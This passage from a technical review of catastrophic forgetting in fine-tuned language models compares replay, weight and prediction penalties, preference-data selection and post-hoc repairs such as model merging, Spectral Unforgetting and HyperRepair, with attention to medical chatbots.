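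### Why replay can help the new task too

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying old data can improve performance on the new task. They trained models with 150 million weights on web text and then on 4 million tokens from a target domain. They calculated that, to match fine-tuning with replay, ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

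The researchers suggest two reasons why replay helps. It slightly steadies the first few steps of fine-tuning, which are unstable, and it limits the overfitting that can occur when a model trains on a small set of examples. Replay helped most when the target material was rare in pretraining. When the researchers moved three quarters of the target data into pretraining, replay no longer helped.

The effect also appeared in two models with 8 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to navigate websites from human demonstrations, and mixing in general instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of about 33%. Llama 3.1 8B learned Basque from 200 million tokens, and replay raised its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%.

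This is encouraging for medical developers with few good consultations to train on, since replay might make the model better at consultations. But Kotha and Liang measured only the new task, so their results don't show how much of its old abilities the model kept.

### When the original data are unavailable

Companies that release a model's weights rarely release its pretraining data, so one solution is to have the starting model write the replay text. Huang and colleagues proposed one such method, self-synthesized rehearsal, in 2024. Marek and colleagues tested a minimal version that needs no stored examples and no description of the old tasks.

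In their simplest experiment, a model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, it lost each task as it learned the next. In a second run, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Mixing these examples into the training data eliminated the forgetting.

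Sampling from a chat model is less straightforward. Developers usually train such a model only on the replies in its example conversations, so it may be bad at inventing a user's messages. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text marker, it wrote passages that resembled pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and Python code.

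This kind of text resembles web pages more than consultations or tool calls, so replaying it may not preserve what the starting model learned after pretraining. Marek and colleagues tested the chat model's old abilities only on benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Instead of this text, the developer of a medical model could collect realistic opening messages from users and patients, have the starting model reply to them, and replay those conversations.

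Replay also changes the advice on learning rates. Marek and colleagues found that, in small models, replay prevented most of the forgetting caused by a high learning rate. Training at that rate took much less time.

### Replaying what the model is about to forget

A developer who trains a model in several stages may still have the data from the earlier ones. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, try to choose which old examples to replay, and when. Their method gives every example a memory strength $m$, which starts at 1 and fades at each step:

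$$m_{t+1}=m_t\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha+\gamma\,\phi(\ell_t)}{S_t}\right).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the model's loss on the example, $\phi$ converts it to a standard scale, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants. A high loss makes the strength fade faster. The stability $S_t$ slows the fading. Each time the model reviews the example, $m$ returns to 1 and $S_t$ generally rises.

The method replays an example with a probability proportional to $m^{-\zeta}$, where $m$ is the example's strength. If $\zeta$ is 1, it picks an example with a strength of 0.25 twice as often as one with a strength of 0.5. Replay is frequent at first, then the gaps between sessions grow and the share of old data shrinks. The idea comes from the human forgetting curve, though Lu and colleagues do not assume that language models forget the way people do.

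They trained models with LoRA on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. These are the final scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | MMLU | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 57.6 | 70.1 | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 58.5 | 70.5 | 29.3 | 52.8 |
| Replay when accuracy drops | 59.5 | 71.7 | 29.9 | 53.7 |
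| MSSR | 59.2 | 72.5 | 31.7 | 54.5 |

MSSR had the best average for all three models in this experiment, but the gains are small and not all of them come from less forgetting. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest gain over fixed replay was in competition mathematics, which the model had just learned. On MMLU, replaying when accuracy dropped did slightly better than MSSR.

Replaying a fixed share of earlier data can improve some abilities and weaken others. In a longer sequence of 11 tasks, it raised one model's accuracy in school mathematics from 52.0% to 63.8% but lowered its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 88.9% to 87.6%. It makes sense to try a fixed share first and add a schedule only if important abilities still decline.

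### What the developers of Aloe mixed in

Aloe is a family of four open medical models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2026) reports SFT on about 2 million examples, a fifth of them general. An earlier version of the paper (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas, Gururajan and colleagues, 2025) lists the general examples by source.

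| Material | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Medical instructions covering 20 kinds of task | 1.2 million |
| Medical questions, about half based on PubMed abstracts and most of the rest from exams, with reasoning by Llama 3.1 70B | 420,000 |
| General instructions and conversations | 269,000 |
| Tool calls and agent tasks | 72,000 |
| Long documents | 60,000 |

The finished models did at least as well on medical questions as the general chat versions that Meta and Alibaba had released. The two Qwen models gained 3.4 and 2.2 points on average, while the two Llama models gained less than one point. HPAI-BSC's published notes on one of the models, *Qwen2.5 Aloe Beta 7B*, describe its results on general benchmarks as competitive with those of leading general models and better than those of other medical models.

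This is weak evidence that the general data prevented a loss. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained Aloe from models that had only been pretrained, not from the released chat versions. After SFT, they merged each Aloe model with the matching chat version, and that merge alone could have supplied general abilities. A clean test would train a second model without the general examples and skip the merge in both. The paper's main evaluations cover medical questions, open-ended medical tasks, doctors' preferences and safety, so they do not show whether the 72,000 examples preserved tool calling.

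### Does general chat protect tool use and planning?

General chat data are probably not enough to prevent the loss. Thede and colleagues mixed general and legal data in equal parts, a far larger share of general data than most developers use, and the Llama models still got worse at calling tools.

There is better evidence that general instructions protect instruction following itself. Adding such instructions to Apertus-70B's medical data restored most of its score on IFEval, but that test is very similar to the added examples. Chat gives a model little practice at stopping to wait for a tool's result, because a chat reply normally runs from start to finish.

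Kotha and Liang's web experiment is a partial exception, because general chat data helped an agent more than demonstrations from a different web task did. But the agent was practising web navigation throughout, so the chat data may have helped it learn that skill but might not preserve the skill without that practice.

The safest choice is to include training examples of each ability that matters. Examples of tool use should include requests that no tool can meet, because without them the repaired theorem prover learned to call tools far too often. Examples of consultations should include patients who leave out important facts, and examples of planning should include complete tasks in which the order of steps affects the result. These examples need not take up much of the training, since tool calls and agent tasks made up only about 3.5% of Aloe's mixture. But no one has tested whether such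 a share would preserve planning in a medical model.

### Elastic weight consolidation

A penalty tries to protect old abilities without practising them. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2016. It adds a cost for moving each weight away from its old value:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2,\qquad F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

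Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. $F_i$ estimates the weight's importance by how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the model's old predictions.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, and a weight with an importance of 100 moves by 0.05. Its penalty term is $\tfrac12\times100\times0.05^2=0.125$. A weight with an importance of 1 could move ten times as far and add the same penalty.

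In the two-weight example used earlier to explain curvature, ordinary training met the new task's requirement that $a+b=0.1$ but raised the old loss by 0.126. With the penalty added, using $\lambda=0.01$ and importances of 100 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, training settles near $a=0.001$ and $b=0.098$. The model still solves the new task almost perfectly, and the old loss rises by only about 0.005.

In a large language model, the importances are much harder to find:

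- The method needs the gradient for each example separately, because it squares the slopes before averaging them. Ordinary training averages first, so slopes with opposite signs cancel out. Kim and colleagues found that methods using separate gradients were very slow even when they served only to select training data.
- The estimate depends on old data, which the developer may not have. If the sample contains no tool calls, weights that matter only for tool calls will appear unimportant.
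- A model with 70 billion weights needs 70 billion importances and a copy of the old weights. At two bytes per number, that is 280 gigabytes on top of the normal memory for training.
- One importance per weight ignores how weights act together. A full table of pairs for the same model would have about $5\times10^{21}$ entries.
- The estimate describes the network near its old weights, and fine-tuning can move it far enough to make the estimate wrong.

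Penalties on weight changes have had modest results in language models. In Zheng and colleagues' test, elastic weight consolidation barely reduced forgetting. A stronger penalty might have preserved more of what the model had learned before, but it would also have made new learning harder. Lin and colleagues found the same trade-off in RLHF.

### Penalising changed predictions

Another option is to let the weights move freely and penalise changes in what the model predicts. Marek and colleagues train on

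$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{replay}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and KL is the divergence between the two models' predictions. The choice of text $x$ matters. OpenAI's penalty in InstructGPT applied to answers on the new prompts, whereas this one applies to text that resembles the old data.

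Plain replay counts only the word that appears in the text as correct, while the penalty uses the probabilities that the starting model gives to each possible next word. If the starting model gives "when" a probability of 60% and "where" 40%, the penalty trains the model to match both. If the starting model wrote the text, the two methods push the weights in the same direction on average, but the penalty does so with less noise.

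Marek and colleagues compared them by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on general knowledge. The penalty almost completely prevented the drop, whether the text came from the model itself or from the public training data of another model, OLMo 3.

Replaying the OLMo data without the penalty caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this happened because the model had to learn another unfamiliar kind of text besides Verilog. Developers who use public data as a substitute should therefore check that the data help, or use them only with the penalty.

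The penalty requires the developer to run the starting model on the replay text to obtain its predictions. The penalty also cannot add capacity to a model that is already full. It protects only the behaviour that appears in the replay text, so the text must also include consultations and tool calls.

### Choosing gentler preference data

When the loss comes from preference training, a developer can also change the new data. Kim and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Their method, BALIGN, scores each pair for three risks:

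- The starting model already strongly favours one of the two answers. If it favours the preferred one, there is little to learn, and if it favours the rejected one, training has to change a lot.
- The answers differ greatly in length, so length can dominate the training signal.
- The pair uses much the same vocabulary as a collection of general tasks. Kim and colleagues expect such pairs to interfere more with old abilities, but in their tests these pairs mainly taught the preferences less well.

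BALIGN puts the three scores on a common scale, adds them with a weight on the third, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. To check the first score, the researchers divided the pairs into five equal groups and trained a separate model on each. Results on general tests fell by 0.08 points for the model trained on the lowest-risk group and by 3.48 points for the model trained on the highest-risk group.

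They then trained two models to be harmless, using either all the pairs or 5% of them. The table shows how much the average score on five general tests fell and how much more often the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, general loss | Llama-3.1-8B, preference gain | Qwen2.5-7B, general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
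| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, nearly all the reduction in loss came from using less data, since training on a random 5% of the data lowered it from 5.42 points to 1.08. BALIGN's main advantage there was better learning of the preferences. For Qwen, careful selection also reduced the loss.

The general tests covered knowledge, instruction following, science questions, programming and mathematics, but not consultations or tool calls. A medical developer who plans preference training could start with a small random sample, which takes no effort to select, and then check whether training on BALIGN's selection gives better results on the abilities that matter.

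## Can lost abilities be restored after training?

Lost abilities can often be restored, at least in part. A developer who still has the starting model can undo much of the damage in minutes by moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back toward their original values, usually with little loss of domain skill. But almost all the evidence comes from exam questions and single replies, and no published repair seems to have restored a medical model's ability to question patients.

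### Averaging two models

The simplest form of model merging, linear averaging, gives every weight a value between its old one and its new one:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{start}}.$$

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.80 to 0.60 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the merged weight is 0.65. With $\alpha=1$ the developer gets the starting model back.

Averaging can do better than trade one ability for the other at a fixed rate. In the two-weight example from the discussion of curvature, fine-tuning raised the old loss from 0 to 0.126 and lowered the new loss from 0.005 to 0. Halfway back, at $a=b=0.025$, the old loss is 0.032 and the new loss is 0.00125, so the average removes three quarters of the damage and keeps three quarters of the gain. This happens because each loss is flat near its own minimum and gets steeper further away, so a short move from either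 minimum raises that loss only slightly.

This only works if the two sets of weights line up. A network's hidden neurons can be reordered without changing what the network does, so two networks trained separately usually end up with different orders, and averaging them would mix unrelated neurons. Models trained from the same starting model normally keep its order, and they are often close enough for the simple picture above to hold roughly.

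Spherical interpolation (SLERP), which Chung and colleagues tried on their theorem prover, merges weights along an arc, which keeps them from shrinking. If two weight vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their plain average has a length of only 0.71, while their SLERP midpoint has a length of 1. But at an angle of 10 degrees, the plain average is only 0.4% too short, so for two closely related models the choice of method should matter much less than the choice of $\alpha$.

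### Averaging against losses from RLHF

Model merging began as a way to reduce communication between computers, according to *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024). In federated learning, several computers train copies of one model on their own data and then average the weights. In their 2023 study of RLHF, Lin and colleagues used averaging to reduce the alignment tax. They say earlier work on averaging language models had not examined this tax.

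They trained OpenLLaMA-3B by repeatedly having it write several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning it on the answer with the highest reward. Each value of $\alpha$, the share of the pre-RLHF model in the average, gives one combination of reward and general ability, so varying $\alpha$ gives a trade-off curve. Averaging gave the best trade-off overall and beat replay on two of three benchmarks, although the replayed text was up to four times as large as the RLHF data. The researchers suggest that the replayed text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was still too small a sample.

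Some layers were better to average than others. Averaging only the lower layers, which are closest to the input, improved both the reward and the general scores. Lin and colleagues argue that this works because both tasks need similar low-level features, such as good representations of words, and the two models have learned partly different ones, so the average can draw on both. Their mathematical argument covers a simplified classifier, not a language model.

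They therefore divided the network into a few parts and gave each its own $\alpha$, chosen to raise the reward without increasing the overall tax. They report that this consistently improved the trade-off between reward and tax, including for the larger Mistral-7B.

### Eight German medical models

The broadest medical test of merging is by Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* They continued pretraining eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text, then merged each one with its own starting model using SLERP. The medical model's share of the attention weights rose from 0% in the first layers to 100% in the last, while its share of the feed-forward weights fell from 100% to 0%.

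The general average below covers five tests in German, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the scores of the starting model, the model after continued pretraining, and the merged model.

| Model | General average (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.4 → 26.0 → 27.2 | 4.3 → 0.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.2 → 40.1 → 41.8 | 31.6 → 24.7 → 32.7 |
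| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.2 → 49.6 → 50.9 | 44.5 → 40.7 → 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 → 62.3 → 63.5 | 48.0 → 62.8 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.3 → 29.8 → 33.2 | 9.4 → 5.1 → 18.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.0 → 45.2 → 48.8 | 34.7 → 32.3 → 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 → 59.7 → 62.4 | 71.2 → 57.9 → 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.1 → 66.5 → 67.1 | 78.8 → 72.0 → 76.2 |

(The paper gives Qwen2.5-3B's starting average as 41.8, but the five scores behind it average 50.2.)

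All eight merged models beat their starting models on the general average, but there was little to repair, because continued pretraining had never lowered that average by more than about 1 point. The mathematics scores are better evidence, since Qwen3-4B lost 13 points there and merging restored all of them. Some of the gains probably have little to do with mathematical ability, though. Qwen3-1.7B ended up 13 points above its starting model in mathematics, but medical web pages contain few school math problems, so better German or a better answer format is a likelier cause.

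The merged models did less well in conversation. Doll and colleagues also tested them on 180 HealthBench conversations, most of them machine-translated into German. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their starting models, and the three largest Qwen3 models all scored lower. The scores are noisy because there were so few conversations, and without scores from before the merge it is impossible to tell which step caused the declines. The general averages showed no sign of a problem.

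### An ability that came from a sibling model

Merging can also give a medical model an ability it never had. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) merged GatorTronLlama, a model trained on hospital notes and medical literature, with Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Model | IFEval (%) | Medical exam average (%) |
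|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama | 22.4 | 69.0 |
| SLERP, 70% Instruct | 51.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.5 | 68.5 |

The merged model follows instructions almost as well as Meta's chat model and does slightly better on the medical exams than either parent. Both parents were trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Base, which had not had Meta's instruction training. GatorTronLlama therefore had no such training to forget, though Lyu and colleagues present merging as a remedy for forgetting.

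This may be even more useful to a developer than a repair, since many medical models also start from a base model that has a chat version. Making nine mixtures took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning GatorTronLlama on about 410,000 medical instructions took over 18 hours. However, the result is weak evidence that merging preserves medical ability, because the two parent models differ by only half a point on the exams, which left very little medical advantage to lose.

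A merged model with 40% Instruct weights also needed fewer examples to learn clinical writing. After training on 64 radiology reports, it summarised new ones as well as GatorTronLlama did after training on 256, judged mainly by overlap with reference summaries. None of the tests involved conversation with patients.

### When merging goes wrong

No mixture of Goedel-Prover-V2 and its starting model was strong at both tool calls and proofs. One likely reason is that so much mathematics training moved the prover's weights too far from the starting model's for the weights in between to work well. Harmon and colleagues also found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting across training pipelines.

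Merging can also bring back unwanted behaviour. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, studied medical models built with two adapters (small sets of added weights, as in LoRA), one trained on medicine and the other on following instructions. After merging, the models could start writing out their reasoning again, even under strict output settings. The two adapters had changed the weights in directions that only partly agreed. In a toy setting, a merge that accounted for this mismatch could reduce the problem or improve accuracy.

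For a medical chatbot this is a practical concern, since visible reasoning was one of the faults that human raters found in HuatuoGPT-o1's consultations.

### Spectral Unforgetting: keeping the strongest changes

Averaging shrinks every part of the weight change equally. *Spectral Unforgetting*, by Abro and Tahir, tries to separate the part that carries the new skill from the part that does the damage. It needs only the starting weights and the fine-tuned weights, and it works on one weight matrix at a time:

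1. Subtract the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the change, $\Delta$.
2. Split $\Delta$ into a sum of simple patterns, $\Delta=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$, where the singular value $s_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$.
3. Set a cutoff based on the median strength. For a square matrix it is about 2.86 times the median.
4. Delete every pattern below the cutoff and leave the others as they are.
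5. Add what remains to the starting weights.

The idea is that training on small batches leaves random noise in the weights, which spreads over many weak patterns, while the new skill sits in a few strong ones. In one matrix from a model with 3 billion weights, only 30 of 3,072 patterns passed the cutoff. Repairing a whole model of this size took at most three minutes on one processor.

Abro and Tahir tested the method on the 14 fine-tuned models described earlier. Where a general score had fallen by at least 3 points, the repair recovered 81% of the loss on average, compared with 76% for a plain half-and-half average. Fine-tuning had also raised many general scores, and the repair kept 73% of those gains, compared with 56% for averaging. With either method, the models kept about 97% of their accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

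Their medical example is Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on MedQA.

| Test (% correct) | Starting model | After MedQA training | Spectral repair | Half-and-half average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Math-500 (harder mathematics) | 53.2 | 26.4 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 47.7 | 36.7 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
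| IFEval | 34.6 | 30.3 | 35.0 | 35.5 |

Both repairs undid most of the damage without lowering the medical score, and they worked about equally well. The model had probably not forgotten arithmetic. It scored 1.1% on school problems but could still solve a quarter of much harder ones, so the low score looks more like the result of a change in how it answered.

The spectral method's advantage over averaging also depends on the model. By the researchers' own measure of balance, it scored better than averaging on six of the seven Qwen models and tied on the other, but averaging scored better on four of the seven Llama models and worse on only one. They tried averaging only at $\alpha=0.5$, so a better ratio might have narrowed the gap on Qwen.

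Abro and Tahir keep the strongest directions of change and delete the weak ones, whereas Palit and colleagues brought back forgotten facts by deleting the strongest direction. Both can be right, because training on a narrow set of answers may concentrate the change in one strong direction, while other training does more scattered damage. If so, no fixed rule about which part of the change to delete is likely to work for every model.

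The repair had mixed effects on refusals. The Llama model refused 87.5% of harmful requests before MedQA training, 79.0% after it, and 84.0% after the repair. The Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 95.0% to 99.5% with training, then fell to 91.5% after the repair. The overall drop from 95.0% to 91.5% could be chance, but developers should test refusals again after any repair.

### HyperRepair: a correction that switches on and off

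Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and attach a small side network that corrects the model's final internal state $h$:

$$h_{\text{repaired}}=h+\lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}.$$

The gate $\lambda(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt $x$. It should be near 1 for general prompts, to apply the correction, and near 0 for prompts from the fine-tuning domain, to preserve what the model learned in fine-tuning.

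The researchers first fine-tuned nine models from one base model, each on a different domain, and used labelled general examples to train a side network for each. They then trained another network, a hypernetwork, to produce the weights of a suitable side network. To repair a new model from the same base, a developer runs 150 general prompts through both that model and the base model, records how their internal states differ at each layer, and gives the differences to the hypernetwork. This takes less than a minute and needs no examples from the new model's domain. The side network adds about 0.13% to the model's size.

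On three domains outside the hypernetwork's training data, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average general score and kept 99.5% of their domain score. Before the repair, they had about 82% of the base models' general score, so the repair recovered roughly 62% of what they had lost.

Even 62% is probably too high, because Tang and colleagues trained the repair largely on the training questions of the same benchmarks they used to test it. One repaired model scored 70.4% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 51.4% for the undamaged base model. The gain over the base model is new learning, and it raises the average along with any real recovery.

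The repair had mixed results on models fine-tuned on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Fine-tuning had lowered the Llama model's MMLU score from 64.0% to 45.3%, and the repair lowered it further, to 38.1%, though several common-sense scores rose. The Qwen model had lost little of its programming ability, and the repair made it slightly worse at programming. Both models' medical scores fell by about 1 point.

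All these models used LoRA, so a gate could switch off the added weights for general prompts. The paper's main comparison does not include this option.

HyperRepair's gate is a problem for medical interviews. "My chest hurts" is a medical prompt, so a well-trained gate would leave the correction off, even though a medical model may need it there to ask questions as it did before fine-tuning. HyperRepair is therefore better suited to restoring a model's programming ability than its ability to talk to patients.

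### What each repair requires

| Repair | Starting weights | Data | Further training | Tests of interaction or planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging or SLERP | Yes, or a sibling's | Only test questions, to choose the ratio | None | Search calls in a theorem prover, with no good mixture; German health conversations, with two of eight models above their starting models |
| Spectral Unforgetting | Yes | None | None | None |
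| HyperRepair | Yes | 150 unlabelled prompts, plus labelled examples to build the hypernetwork | None for the damaged model, but a lot beforehand | None |
| SFT on a small repair set | Not for the training itself | About 100 good examples | A short run | BFCL, where single-turn tool calls mostly returned and multi-turn tasks mostly did not |

If the starting weights are available, it makes sense to try averaging first, since it takes minutes and undid damage nearly as well as the newer methods. Choosing $\alpha$ takes more work. Choosing it by exam scores alone may produce a model that talks badly to patients, so developers should also test each candidate in simulated consultations and use different simulated patients for the final test.

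The first three repairs require the weights of the starting model or a related one. A hospital that has bought a finished medical model without access to either can only use better prompts or train the model on a small repair set. Of these methods, only the repair set trains the model in the missing skill. If a model questions patients badly because it never learned to do it well, moving its weights back towards the starting model cannot help much.
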